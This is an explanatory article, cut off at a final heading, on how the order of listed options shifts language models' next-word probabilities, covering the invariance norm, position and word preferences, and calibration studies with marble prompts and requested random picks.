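# How the order of options changes a language model's next-word probabilities

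## What a next-word probability is and what reordering should leave unchanged

A language model is a computer program that takes a stretch of text, the prompt, and assigns a probability to every word that could come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large models of this kind. Suppose that one of these models receives the following unfinished passage:

> Nora has one tin of green paint and one tin of blue paint. She opens a tin without looking. The colour inside is

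Suppose that it then receives the same passage with the tins in the other order:

> Nora has one tin of blue paint and one tin of green paint. She opens a tin without looking. The colour inside is

Both passages describe the same situation, and neither gives a reason to expect one colour over the other, so the probability of "green" should be one half in each. In many language models it is not one half, and it changes when the tins swap places, sometimes enough to make the other colour more likely. Researchers have measured this order dependence with multiple-choice tests, choices between investments and prompts about marbles in a bag, among other things.

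### From text to probabilities

The units a model works with are tokens: whole words, pieces of words and punctuation marks, all from a fixed vocabulary. For each token in the vocabulary the model computes a raw score, the logit, which can be any positive or negative number. A function named softmax then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, write it as

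P(i) = exp(uᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ / T)

where uᵢ is the logit of token i, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is the temperature, a setting that whoever runs the model can choose. As T falls towards zero, all the probability gathers on the token with the highest logit. As T grows without limit, the probabilities even out across the vocabulary and the output turns to gibberish.

Dividing one token's probability by another's cancels the sum in the formula. At a temperature of 1, the logarithm of that ratio, called the log-odds, is the difference between the two tokens' logits. Log-odds of zero mean that the tokens are equally likely, and positive log-odds mean that the token in the numerator is more likely. Most calculations of order effects are easier in log-odds.

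The words "green", "Green" and "green" with a space in front are usually separate tokens. In *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts*, the study behind the marble prompts, Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues (2024) therefore add up the probabilities of such variants. Below, "next-word probability" means this total. Some probability also goes to words outside the list. In the example about Nora's colour, the next word could be "a", as in "a surprise", or "still", as in "still wet". If green and blue together receive only 0.30, the split between them is hard to interpret. Lovering and colleagues suggest interpreting the split only when the total is above about 0.75.

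To produce text, a program has to pick a token from the distribution. It can sample, which Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in the textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, describe as choosing a word at random according to the probabilities, adding it to the text and computing a new distribution for the next position. Or it can use greedy decoding, which Wiegmann, Hagen and colleagues (2024), in the lecture notes *Text Generation*, define as always taking the most probable token. With greedy decoding, even a small difference in probability can determine the output every time. If "green" has a probability of 0.55 and "blue" 0.45, sampling yields green in about 55 runs out of 100, while greedy decoding yields it in all 100.

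An experimenter can also read the probabilities directly, without generating text. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin, a sentence about liking Jackie Chan is followed by a statement that its sentiment is "positive" or "negative". The experimenter classifies the sentence by comparing the probabilities of those two words.

Training also affects how much probability the options receive. A base model, trained only to predict text, might continue the paint passage as a short story. An instruction-tuned model, which is a base model trained further on instructions and suitable responses, is more likely to continue with one of the two colours. Lovering and colleagues found that instruction tuning usually raised the total probability on the options in the prompt. That total doesn't determine how the model divides probability between them.

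### The invariance norm

Researchers judge these results against a norm of invariance. If the order of a list carries no information about what comes next, rearranging the list should not change any option's probability.

The norm does not require the options to have equal probabilities. A model that gives "green" 0.70 in both versions of the paint passage satisfies it, even though the odds are wrong. Equality is a further requirement that applies only where the options are on a par. In the clearest example, Buchanan and Foster offer a model the same investment portfolio twice, once as Option A and once as Option B. Their condition, called reflexivity after an axiom of choice theory, is that two labels for one alternative should receive the same probability. Any difference between the labels' probabilities must come from the presentation, because the portfolios are identical.

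The order of a list often carries information, and the norm does not apply in those cases. "Her favourite colours, best first, are green and blue" is a ranking, so reversing the colours changes the meaning. The same is true of "the door and the gate are green and blue respectively". Order also matters for the steps in a recipe, the events in a history, and any list followed by "the latter".

Conventional pairs are a less obvious exception. English speakers write "salt and pepper" far more often than "pepper and salt", though both are grammatical. *Behavioral and Representational Evidence of Binomial Ordering Preferences in Large Language Models* (2026) compares how often each order appears in a large body of text with the probability that a model gives it. The unusual order of such a pair is a small piece of evidence about the writer or the occasion, so a good predictor of text might reasonably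 respond to it. Base models might reasonably respond to order in other text too. If people who mention two things tend to return to the one they mentioned last, an accurate prediction of their prose will also favor that one. The norm is best justified where the prompt fixes the odds, as in the example of Nora's unseen tins, or where the options are identical.

Some hosted models return slightly different numbers for the same request, so an experimenter also has to rule out this noise before counting a change as a breach of the norm. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) checked this on Jev, a hosted model that returns a probability for each option. Repeating 493 identical requests to choose between two items reproduced the same winner in 98.6% of cases. Swapping the order of the pair changed the winner in 8.8% of cases in one of the paper's studies and 8.5% in another. The 1.4% noise rate in the repeated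 requests is too low to explain most of those changes.

### Word, position and letter preference

In this literature, a "preference" is a statistical tendency in a model's probabilities. The term doesn't imply that the model wants or intends anything.

A model has a word preference when it favors a particular word wherever that word appears in the list. If "blue" gets 0.65 in both versions of the paint passage, the model has a word preference for "blue". A model has a position preference when it favors a particular place in the list, whichever option is there. If "green" gets 0.65 in the first version and "blue" gets 0.65 in the second, the model favors the first place in the list. Most real cases are a mixture of both.

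Labeling the options adds a letter preference, a tendency to give a label such as A a higher probability regardless of which option it marks. In *AnyJev Technical Report*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) read decisions from the next-word probabilities of ordinary instruction-tuned models and treat label and position preferences as two distinct defects. They report that the models give higher probabilities to "Yes" than to "No", and to earlier letters than to later ones, whatever the input.

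In the usual multiple-choice layout, swapping the options cannot separate a preference for a letter from a preference for a position. The letter A labels the first option both before and after the swap, so a preference for A and a preference for the top of the list produce the same numbers. To separate them, an experimenter has to shuffle the letters as well. *Maya a1* (2026) does this with a model that chooses among options without writing text. Every option has the same description, and the letters are assigned to positions at random. Averaging over letters then isolates the effect of position, and averaging over positions isolates the effect of the letter. Both effects appeared, and a change to the model's design that removed the position preference did not remove the letter preference. This is good evidence that the two preferences can have separate causes, at least in this type of model.

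### Two meanings of calibration

Researchers call a model "calibrated" in two different senses, and order effects bear on each of them differently.

Lovering and colleagues define context calibration as a model giving the relevant next words probabilities proportional to the odds that its prompt states or implies. With three green tins and one blue, "green" should get three times the probability of "blue".

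A model has accuracy calibration when its confidence matches how often it is right. About 80% of the answers to which it gives a confidence of 0.80 should be correct. Judging this takes many questions with known answers, whereas a single prompt can show a failure of context calibration. "What is the capital of Australia?" has a correct answer and states no odds, so only accuracy calibration applies to it. In the paint passage, a perfectly context-calibrated model would give "green" a probability of 0.50, but neither colour is the right answer.

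A model that is context-calibrated under every order of a list must also satisfy the invariance norm, because the stated odds do not change with the order. An accuracy-calibrated model need not satisfy it. If a test has two options per question and the correct one comes first 70% of the time, a model that always gives 0.70 to the first option is perfectly accuracy-calibrated on that test, even though its output depends only on position. Satisfying the invariance norm does not guarantee accuracy calibration either. Zhang and colleagues found that reducing order dependence did not make confidence match accuracy, and they correct confidence in a separate step that needs examples with known answers.

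### Splitting a lean with two orders

With two options, A and B, asking the same question in both orders is enough to divide a model's lean into two parts. (A and B here are names for the options themselves, such as green and blue, and do not appear in the prompt.) Let d be the lean toward A's content, in log-odds, and let b be the lean toward the first place. A negative d favours B, and a negative b favours the second place. If the two leans simply add, then

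- when A comes first, the log-odds of A are d + b;
- when A comes second, the log-odds of A are d − b.

*DIAL* (Cai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) uses this form for language models that judge which of two texts is better. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* (Butler and Whelan, 2000) traces the idea to a 1977 model by Davidson and Beaver for taste tests, where the first sample may have an advantage, and for sport, where the home team usually does. That model multiplies the strength of the first item by a constant, and taking logarithms turns the multiplication into adding b.

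Because the other term cancels in each case, half the sum of the two log-odds is d and half their difference is b. For example, with the invented values d = 0.4 and b = 1.0, A has log-odds of 1.4 when it comes first, a probability of about 0.80. When A comes second, its log-odds are −0.6, a probability of about 0.35. Half the sum of 1.4 and −0.6 is 0.4, and half their difference is 1.0. With no position bias (b = 0), A would have a probability of about 0.60 in both orders.

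The other rows of this table are invented too.

| d (lean to A) | b (lean to first place) | A's probability when first | A's probability when second | Does the favourite change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.80 | 0.35 | yes |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 | no |
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.73 | 0.27 | yes |
| 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.95 | 0.73 | no |
| 0.4 | −1.0 | 0.35 | 0.80 | yes |

The favourite changes exactly when |b| > |d|, because d + b and d − b then have opposite signs. A count of changed answers can therefore miss a lean toward the first place. In the row with d = 2.0, the lean is as strong as in the top row and A's probability drops by 22 points, but A is the favourite in both orders.

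The rule also implies that answers should change mostly when the options have similar probabilities, because if |b| > |d|, the gap in log-odds under either order is smaller than 2|b|. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) found this pattern in multiple-choice tests, where the answer changed mostly on questions whose two leading options had similar probabilities in the original order. In a typical case, when one question's answer changed and another's did not, the question whose answer changed had the smaller gap about 85% of the time.

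Temperature divides both the content difference d and the position bonus b by the same number, so it never changes which option is more likely in a given order, but it does change how often each option appears in sampled text. At a temperature of 0.5, the example's probabilities of 0.80 and 0.35 become 0.94 and 0.23. Under greedy decoding, A appears every time it comes first and never when it comes second. In *Self-Recognition in Language Models*, Davidson, Surkov and colleagues (2024) point out that when b is much larger than d, the model chooses whichever option is in the favoured position. Pooling the choices from both orders then gives an even split however good or bad the options are, so someone who sees only the choices can't tell which option the model prefers for its content. The log-odds would still show d. They also found that models tended to be more accurate when they chose against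 their usual position preference, which makes sense if only a large d can overcome b.

A single pair of prompts cannot test the assumption that the leans add, because two measurements always yield some value of d and some value of b. The assumption matters when someone treats b as a fixed property of a model and applies it to other questions, and the evidence is mostly against doing so. In *JEV versus LLMs*, the same model leaned toward the second place in one study and showed almost no average lean in the other. Davidson and colleagues found that Gemini 1.0 Pro had no position preference with two options but a strong preference for the later places with three or five. Lovering and colleagues found that the effect of order depended on which colours were in the list.

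Zhang and colleagues rotated a list of 20 options so that each option appeared in all 20 positions, then averaged each option's log-probabilities. If each log-probability were the sum of an option's score and a position's score, the position scores would cancel, and reversing the original list would change no answers. Reversal still changed 13.8% of answers in a task about bank customers' requests and 18.3% in one about newsgroup posts, down from about 33% in both before averaging. Rotation leaves most options with the same neighbours, and Zhang and colleagues point to those neighbours as a remaining source of order dependence.

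## Experiments with stated odds: the marble prompts

Suppose a bag holds 98 blue marbles and 99 red ones. A marble drawn at random has a just over 50% chance of being red. Lovering and colleagues gave gpt-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, a sentence that described this bag and stopped just before the colour of the marble. The model gave "red" a probability of 99.7%.

Because the prompt states the odds, each colour has a correct probability. An experimenter can measure how far a model's probability is from the correct one, and whether it changes when the prompt lists the same marbles in the other order. A single prompt can't isolate the effect of order. Red was the more common colour in the bag and the second colour in the sentence, and gpt-4o may also give "red" a higher probability than other colours regardless of the odds or the order. Any of these could have contributed to the 99.7%.

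### How the prompts vary

To tell such causes apart, Lovering and colleagues built colour prompts from five templates. In one, Jane picks a marble from a bag at random. The others involve an urn, a pile of shirts, cans of paint, and the coloured bibs that children wear at soccer practice. Each template has slots for two colours and two counts. Eleven colours give 110 ordered pairs. The counts come from three scales: the numbers 1 to 10, ten numbers between 10 and 100, and ten between 100 and 999. Pairing every number with every number on the same scale gives 100 pairs of counts per scale. All combinations of template, scale, counts and colours make 165,000 prompts.

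This full crossing means every bag appears in both orders. For example, the set includes both "17 red and 99 blue" and "99 blue and 17 red".

Two smaller sets of prompts test whether the results hold beyond colours. One has 33,600 word problems, such as one in which lightning strikes a tree in a grove of 17 spruces and 99 cedars. The other has 4,500 prompts in which someone picks an integer at random from a short range, so every number in the range should be equally likely.

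The study covers twelve models. Eight are open models, which anyone can download, in both base and instruction-tuned versions: Mistral-7B-v0.1 and v0.3, Mixtral-8x7B, Yi-1.5-9B and 34B, Llama-3.1-8B, and gemma-2-9b and 27b. The number before the "B" is roughly the model's size in billions of parameters. The other four are OpenAI's gpt-3.5, gpt-4-turbo, gpt-4o-mini and gpt-4o, covered only in instruction-tuned form.

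The tuned models also received an instruction before each passage. One version reads, "Produce tokens with probability calibrated to the numbers in context." The base models received only the passage. A difference between a base model and its tuned version could therefore come from the tuning, the instruction, or both.

Asking for probabilities that match the counts weakens the objection that a chatbot asked for the colour of an unseen marble might reasonably give its best guess, which is red for the first bag. Giving a best guess also wouldn't justify a preference for whichever colour comes first.

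### Three measurements

Lovering and colleagues first measure probability mass, their name for the total probability on the valid options.

They then measure the distance between the model's probabilities and the correct ones. They use the Wasserstein distance, which in general measures how far one would have to move one distribution to turn it into another. For two options, their published values equal the ordinary straight-line distance

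distance = √((π₁ − p₁)² + (π₂ − p₂)²)

where p₁ and p₂ are the correct probabilities and π₁ and π₂ are the model's. If the model's two probabilities add up to one, both errors have the same size, and the distance is that size times √2, or about 1.41. With 51 marbles of one colour and 98 of another, the correct probabilities are 0.34 and 0.66. A model that gives everything to the more common colour is off by 0.34 and scores 0.48. One that gives everything to the rarer colour is off by 0.66 and scores 0.93.

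The last measurement is relative entropy. Entropy is a measure of spread: with two options it is 1 bit when they are equally likely and 0 when one of them has all the probability. Relative entropy in this study is the entropy of the model's probabilities minus the entropy of the correct ones, so a negative value means that the model concentrates its probability too much. (Elsewhere the same term usually refers to a different quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence.)

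### A fixed 70/30 split beats every model

The table gives the results for the colour prompts. The first four rows are simple rules that Lovering and colleagues used for comparison, and the rest are tuned models.

| Rule or model | Probability mass | Distance (0 is perfect) | Relative entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% to the more common colour, 30% to the other | 1.00 | 0.15 | +0.02 |
| Mild random split | 1.00 | 0.27 | +0.11 |
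| 100% to the more common colour | 1.00 | 0.47 | −0.86 |
| 100% to the first colour | 1.00 | 0.71 | −0.86 |
| gpt-3.5 | 1.00 | 0.30 | −0.35 |
| gpt-4o | 1.00 | 0.40 | −0.61 |
| gpt-4o-mini | 1.00 | 0.40 | −0.53 |
| gemma-2-27b | 1.00 | 0.40 | −0.63 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.80 | 0.40 | −0.11 |
| gpt-4-turbo | 1.00 | 0.42 | −0.65 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 0.76 | 0.48 | −0.36 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 0.99 | 0.49 | −0.55 |
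| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 0.54 | 0.50 | −0.21 |
| gemma-2-9b | 0.99 | 0.50 | −0.44 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 0.99 | 0.51 | −0.67 |
| Yi-1.5-34B | 0.62 | 0.55 | −0.45 |

The best model, gpt-3.5, is off by about 21 percentage points on average, compared with about 11 for the 70/30 rule. Applying the rule requires comparing the two counts but not calculating their ratio.

Even a rule that ignored the counts and always answered 50/50 would beat every model, and it would also satisfy the invariance norm. Always choosing the more common colour scores 0.47, so the correct probability of the rarer colour must average 0.47/1.41, or about 0.33. An even split would therefore be off by 0.17 on average and score about 0.24.

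The models do badly mostly because they are too certain. All twelve tuned models have negative relative entropy on the colour prompts, and several come close to the value for putting all the probability on one colour. Researchers call it mode collapse when a model gives nearly all the probability to one of several valid outputs.

On the colour prompts, the base models' relative entropy runs from +0.02 to +0.13, so their probabilities have about the right amount of spread. This measure doesn't check whether each colour gets the right probability. The tuned versions' relative entropy is half a bit lower on average.

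Lovering and colleagues give a reason to expect some spread from a model trained only to predict text. If the same word follows in 80 of 100 similar passages, a model that gives it a probability of 0.80 every time accumulates a training penalty of 21.7 (the sum of the negative base-10 logarithms of the probabilities it gave to the words that came next). A model that gives it 0.99 accumulates 40.3, almost all of it from the 20 exceptions. Prediction training therefore rewards calibration, provided that outcomes in real text match the stated odds. They may not match, and a model trained only on stories in which unlikely things happen could learn to give unlikely outcomes high probabilities.

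It is harder to say whether tuning made the models better or worse on the colour prompts overall. The base models' distances, 0.47 to 0.60, are mostly larger than those of the tuned versions, but the base models put only 0.30 to 0.54 of their probability on the two colours, and missing probability alone increases the distance. If the correct odds were one to two and a model gave each colour 0.19, its distance would be 0.50 even though it favoured neither colour.

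The number ranges allow a better comparison because the base models assign valid numbers a total probability of 0.82 to 0.96. Distances run from 0.13 to 0.21 for the base models and from 0.22 to 0.71 for the tuned open models. An even choice would give the top number 23% on average, but it received 28% in base models and 66% in tuned models. The top number was the same before and after tuning in 48% of cases, so tuning often raised the probability of the number that was already most likely.

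On the word problems, every tuned model scored worse than the rule of always choosing the more common option. The OpenAI models put 0.46 to 0.60 of their probability on the valid words. This accounts for only part of their distances of 0.57 to 0.62, because a model that put 0.55 on the valid words and divided it in the correct proportion of one to two would have a distance of about 0.34.

### When white comes second

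The distances show that the models are wrong but not how. For example, gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini behave quite differently, although both have an average distance of 0.40. Lovering and colleagues therefore compare each model's outputs with several reference behaviours. "Pick first" puts all the probability on the first option, and "pick second" puts it all on the second. "Pick higher" and "pick lower" put it all on the option with the larger or smaller count. "Calibrated" matches the odds, and "null" means the model gives most of its probability to words outside the list. They assign one label to a whole set of prompts with varied counts, choosing the behaviour closest to the model's outputs.

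The OpenAI models and gemma-2-27b tend to pick the colour with the higher count. gpt-4o-mini also often picks the first colour regardless of the counts, while Llama-3.1-8B often picks the second. These patterns describe the models' outputs, and Lovering and colleagues caution that they don't identify causes.

Purple and white provide the clearest case. When purple came first and white second, gpt-4o-mini gave purple most of the probability in all 100 combinations of counts. When white came first, it favoured the more common colour in 99 of 100, according to a later account of the results, Kensho's *Language Models Struggle With Numeric Calibration* (2025). (Kensho is the company whose researchers led the study.)

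Both sets of 100 prompts describe the same bags and give the number of marbles of each colour. When a bag has more white marbles than purple, as nearly half do, gpt-4o-mini favours whichever colour the prompt mentions first.

Lovering and colleagues describe this as an interaction between word and order, but it could also arise from two constant biases that add together. Suppose that gpt-4o-mini favours "purple" over "white" and also favours the first place, with about equal strength in log-odds. The two biases reinforce each other and outweigh the counts when purple comes first, but they cancel when white comes first, so the model's pick follows the counts. The effect of order on the model's picks then depends on the colours, although neither bias has changed. The paper sorts the outputs by behaviour, but a fit to the log-odds across all 110 ordered pairs could show whether constant biases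 are enough to explain the results.

The colours that matter most vary from model to model. Putting white first made the probabilities more accurate for most of the models, though this doesn't mean that they favoured white. Lovering and colleagues ranked the colours by how their place in the list affected the results, and compared the rankings between models. They think that training data help to form these patterns, since similar models tend to have similar rankings, but the evidence is mixed. The rankings of gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini agree to some degree, with a correlation of 0.46. However, the highest correlation, 0.62, is between gpt-4o and Google's gemma-2-9b, and the rankings of gpt-4o and gpt-4-turbo, both from OpenAI, are negatively correlated, at −0.61.

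### 51 purple and 98 white

An appendix to the study gives exact probabilities for two prompts. One lists 51 purple marbles and then 98 white ones, and the other lists 51 white and then 98 purple. The first colour should receive a probability of 0.34 in both prompts.

| Model | "51 purple, 98 white": purple / white | "51 white, 98 purple": white / purple | What it favours both times |
|---|---|---|---|
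| Correct | 0.342 / 0.657 | 0.342 / 0.657 | the more common colour |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 0.999 / 0.000 | 0.951 / 0.048 | the first colour |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 0.938 / 0.000 | 0.035 / 0.886 | purple |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 1.000 / 0.000 | 0.101 / 0.899 | purple |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.687 / 0.279 | 0.027 / 0.955 | purple |
| gpt-4-turbo | 0.014 / 0.985 | 0.000 / 1.000 | the second colour |

gpt-4o came closest to the correct answer in the purple-first prompt, with 0.245 for purple, and gpt-4o-mini gave purple 0.998. For the white-first prompt, the published table has identical figures for these two models to three decimal places, which may be a copying slip.

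Mistral-7B-v0.3 has a word preference, at least for this pair of prompts, because it favoured purple in both positions and with both counts. Yi-1.5-9B appears to prefer the first position, but it may instead prefer the lower count. The two prompts swap the colours without swapping the counts, so the first colour is always the rarer one. Similarly, gpt-4-turbo may favour either the second position or the higher count.

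Two more prompts would separate these possibilities. The table shows what each behaviour would choose.

| Prompt | Pick first | Pick lower | Pick second | Pick higher | Always purple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51 purple, 98 white | purple | purple | white | white | purple |
| 51 white, 98 purple | white | white | purple | purple | purple |
| 98 purple, 51 white | purple | white | white | purple | purple |
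| 98 white, 51 purple | white | purple | purple | white | purple |

In the top two rows, "pick first" and "pick lower" give the same answer, and so do "pick second" and "pick higher". The rules in each pair give different answers only in the bottom two rows. The main experiment includes all four kinds of prompt, so its labels can distinguish a preference for a position from a preference for a count. A direct test of invariance to order also needs the bottom rows, because it must compare two descriptions of the same bag, such as "51 purple, 98 white" and "98 white, 51 purple". The appendix compares two different bags.

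The appendix pair can still isolate the preference for a word, because place and count stay the same when the colours swap. Llama-3.1-8B gives the first colour log-odds of 0.90 when it is purple and −3.57 when it is white. Half the difference, about 2.2, is the preference for purple. Half the sum, about −1.3, combines the effects of place and count, which these two prompts can't separate. All five models in the table give the first colour a higher probability when it is purple, though the difference is small for Yi-1.5-9B, which favours the first colour in both prompts. These results come from single prompts, and another template might give different values.

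### Equal counts and reversed counts

In the colour prompts, only ten of the 100 count pairs on each scale have exactly equal odds, and the study's main results don't report those pairs separately. Another appendix gives some information about them by showing how often each model's distance from the correct probabilities was below 0.05, which is an error of less than about 3.5 percentage points. It has a grid for each model, with one cell for each pair of counts, and Lovering and colleagues describe each cell as a count out of 500.

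The table averages the cells for three OpenAI models, assuming that each grid runs from the smallest number to the largest.

| Model | Equal counts | First colour more common | Second colour more common |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o | 73 | 33 | 8 |
| gpt-4o-mini | 33 | 63 | 24 |
| gpt-4-turbo | 48 | 7 | 32 |

When the prompt stated equal numbers of each colour, gpt-4o split its probability almost evenly in about 15% of prompts, and the other two models did so less often. In the rest, the models favoured one colour by a noticeable margin.

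The last two columns cover the same bags in opposite orders, so they would match if order had no effect. gpt-4o is about four times as likely to be accurate when the more common colour comes first, and gpt-4-turbo is more than four times as likely to be accurate when it comes second. One possible explanation for gpt-4o's result is that it has a bias toward the second option as well as its strong bias toward the colour with the higher count. The two biases would reinforce each other when the more common colour comes second, as in the bag with 99 red marbles, and would partly cancel when it comes first.

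People also have trouble with even odds. In a coin-guessing game, ten volunteers and three OpenAI models had to produce sequences of 100 heads-or-tails choices while a simple program tried to predict each choice from the earlier ones. The program would have been wrong half the time if the choices were random. It was wrong 33% of the time for the volunteers and between 33% and 40% for the models.

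### Other wordings and the frequency of numbers

To test whether the results depended on the exact wording of just five templates, Lovering and colleagues had gpt-4o write 500 new templates, as well as 500 introductions, each one to ten sentences long, to put before the original passages. They tried both on three tuned models, Llama-3.1-8B, Yi-1.5-9B and gemma-2-9b. The introductions made no clear difference to the average distance. The new templates made it somewhat worse for Llama-3.1-8B, by 0.02 to 0.05, and for Yi-1.5-9B, by 0.09 to 0.13.

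So the poor calibration doesn't depend on the original wording. The check is less informative about order, because it reports only average distances, and a model could switch its preference from the first colour to the second without changing the average. Within the original prompts, the scale of the numbers had little effect on the patterns of preference, but the template had a larger effect on some models.

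Lovering and colleagues also compared each model's errors with the gap in how often the prompt's two numbers appear in text. The models' makers hadn't published their training data, so the researchers counted numbers in Dolma, a public collection of three trillion tokens. In base models, larger gaps went with larger errors on the colour prompts, with correlations between 0.55 and 0.71. In the OpenAI models, larger gaps went with smaller errors, with correlations between −0.40 and −0.61.

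Frequency may not be the cause. Small numbers are generally more common in text than large ones, so two numbers that differ a lot in frequency probably also differ a lot in size. When one count is much larger than the other, a model that splits its probability fairly evenly is more wrong, while a model that picks the higher count is less wrong. That alone would produce a positive correlation in the base models and a negative one in the OpenAI models. Lovering and colleagues present the result as a correlation and suggest retraining models under controlled conditions to test for a causal effect.

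### Newer models

Kensho later ran 10,000 new examples on each of several models newer than those in the original study, including gpt-4.1, gpt-4.1-mini, gpt-5.1 and gpt-5.2. None had a lower average distance than gpt-4o.

Two of the models are equally overconfident, but order would affect them differently. gpt-4.1-mini almost always picked the first colour, so reversing the list would nearly always change its favourite. gpt-5.2 always picked the colour with the higher count, so reversing the list wouldn't change its favourite, except perhaps when the counts are equal. It is still badly calibrated, because it gives red a probability near 1 even when only a small majority of the marbles are red.

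Kensho also describes gpt-4o-mini as almost always picking the first colour in the new examples. This must be a stronger preference than in the original experiment, because the model's average distance there was 0.40, and always picking the first colour would have given about 0.71. Some of the difference may come from the new examples. Results also changed somewhat between runs, even with a fixed random seed, though the overall patterns were fairly stable.

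Users can't see next-word probabilities for most of OpenAI's recent models, which limits tests of this kind. The probabilities are available for gpt-5.1 and gpt-5.2, but only with reasoning turned off, so the marble results don't cover what these models would do if they worked through the odds first.

Reasoning may not be enough to fix the problem. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) reports that outputs can differ substantially from a distribution given in the prompt even when the model's written reasoning suggests that it understood the distribution. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) describes a similar gap with a biased coin. A model told that heads has a probability of 0.7 will repeat that figure if asked, but its next-word probabilities for the flip don't match it. In *Certain but not Probable?* (2025), GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-Chat answered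 "heads" in every sample when the coin was fair.

There is better evidence that training can at least partly correct the failure. Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, tested twelve open models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3, Llama 3.2 and GPT-OSS families. They asked for one random number from a named distribution and compared the next-token probabilities with the correct ones. Extra training on artificial examples reduced the mismatch about tenfold, even on kinds of distribution left out of the training, so models of this size can do much better than the originals did. Most of these prompts name a distribution and its parameters instead of listing options, so the improvement is in calibration, and it is not yet known how much of it would carry over to a bag of marbles described in two orders.

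## Experiments that ask for a random pick

The marble prompts describe a random draw and stop just before the result. Experimenters can also ask a model to pick at random itself, choosing heads or tails, one of two words, or a number from 1 to 100. They usually send the same request a hundred times or more, each in a new conversation, and count the answers.

### What counts and probabilities each miss

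Counting answers works with any model, including those whose makers don't publish next-word probabilities. It also accounts for any reasoning the model writes before it answers, which a probability reading handles badly. As *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* points out, the model may already have chosen an answer in its reasoning, so the probabilities that follow reflect that choice. Suppose a model's reasoning ends at "red" in half of all conversations and at "blue" in the other half. The probability of "red" just before the answer would be close to 0 or 1 every time, while the counts would be even.

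However, counts from 100 calls give only rough estimates of probabilities. A word that never appears could still have a probability of about 3%, or of one in a million. An even split is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way, which is enough to hide a small effect of order.

*3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (Ansari, 2026) calculates the probability of every possible answer to a request for a random whole number. For each number, it multiplies the probabilities of the number's tokens by the probability that the model stops there. Without the stopping probability, the figure for "1" would include longer answers such as "17". In a check against 5,000 sampled answers from one small model, the most common number had a calculated probability of 0.579 and an observed share of 0.587.

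The calculation also shows how often a model gives a valid answer. When the range was 1 to 30, the base model Mistral-7B-v0.3 had the most even distribution of any model in the study, but only 2.7% of its probability was on valid answers. Counting only the valid answers would have made it look like the best random number generator in the study.

Asking for many picks in one conversation isn't a good substitute for separate calls, because later answers depend on earlier ones. Yang and Zhang (2025), in *Failure to Mix*, asked several models for ten digits at once, each with a 15% chance of being "1". Independent draws would often contain no "1", or three or more. Most of the models gave exactly one "1" far more often than chance would, so the total looks about right even though the individual picks aren't random.

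### Eleven pairs of words in both orders

In their basic prompt, Yang and Zhang ask for a single digit, "1" or "0", and state the probability of each. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, answered "1" in only 2 of 100 calls when the stated probability of "1" was 45%. Once that probability passed 50%, it answered "1" almost every time, so a graph of its answers against the stated probability is close to a step. Raising the temperature to 2, the highest setting available, made essentially no difference. Seven other models produced the same kind of step.

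The researchers then replaced the digits with eleven pairs of words, such as "sun" and "moon" or "cat" and "dog", and gave each word a probability of 50%. They designated one word in each pair and tested both orders. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the designated word 75.5% of the time when it came first and 62.6% when it came second.

Those two figures would add up to 100% if only position mattered, and they would be equal if only the words mattered. The result lies between these two cases. When the designated word was listed second, the other word was listed first and won 37.4% of the time. The first-listed word therefore won about 56% of the time overall, which is the average of 75.5% and 37.4%. This average doesn't depend on which word the researchers designated.

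The effect of order varied between word pairs. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose "sun" over "moon" in 98% of calls, averaged over both orders, so order could have had little effect on that pair. For "cat" and "dog", it mostly chose whichever came first. Alibaba's Qwen 3 favored the first option much more strongly than Gemini did. "Day", paired with "night", was the only word that Qwen 3 preferred strongly enough to outweigh the effect of position.

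Yang and Zhang next lowered the designated word's probability from 50% to 49% but still listed it first. Gemini 2.5 Pro then chose that word 0% of the time for all eleven pairs, including the one with "sun".

### Why one percentage point outweighs order

The paint example split a model's lean into two parts, and here we need a third term. Let s be the amount that the stated odds add to the designated word's log-odds. When the designated word comes first, its log-odds are d + b + s, where d is the lean toward the word and b is the lean toward the first place.

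At 50% each, the stated odds favour neither word, so s is zero and d and b decide the outcome. At 49% to 51%, s should be −0.04, a change too small to notice. In Gemini 2.5 Pro the change was far larger. The word's probability fell from about 98% to under 3%, which is a drop of more than 7 in log-odds. The model's answers depend on which percentage is higher and hardly at all on how much higher it is, so order matters at a tie, where neither is higher.

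The balance between these terms was different in gpt-4o-mini. With 51 purple marbles listed before 98 white ones, the counts should have lowered purple's log-odds by 0.65, but the model still favored purple because its apparent biases toward the word "purple" and toward the first option outweighed any effect of the counts.

The form of the prompt may explain part of the contrast. A biased-coin prompt states percentages, while the marble prompt gives two counts in the middle of a story. Gemini 2.5 Pro can also reason before it answers, whereas the marble figures cover only the very next word. The marble study did not include Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the two results differ in both model and prompt. gpt-5.2 is a closer match for Gemini, and it always chose the more common colour in Kensho's tests.

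The step remained even when models worked out the odds correctly. In another of Yang and Zhang's prompts, the model had to assign a stretch of genetic material to gene A or gene B, and the figures implied that it should choose A 40% of the time. All five models tested calculated the 40% but chose A in almost no calls.

The rule that the higher percentage wins is also less reliable with three options. Yang and Zhang fixed the probability of "1" at 40%, varied that of "2", and gave "0" the remainder. When "2" had 10%, "0" had 50% and should have won under the rule, but the share of answers that were "0" ranged from none to all, depending on the model. A ten-point lead was therefore not enough for some models, although a two-point lead had decided every word pair for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Yang and Zhang suspected a bias against the digit "0", against the last option in the list, or both, so they tested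 the word pairs.

### Lists of four and five

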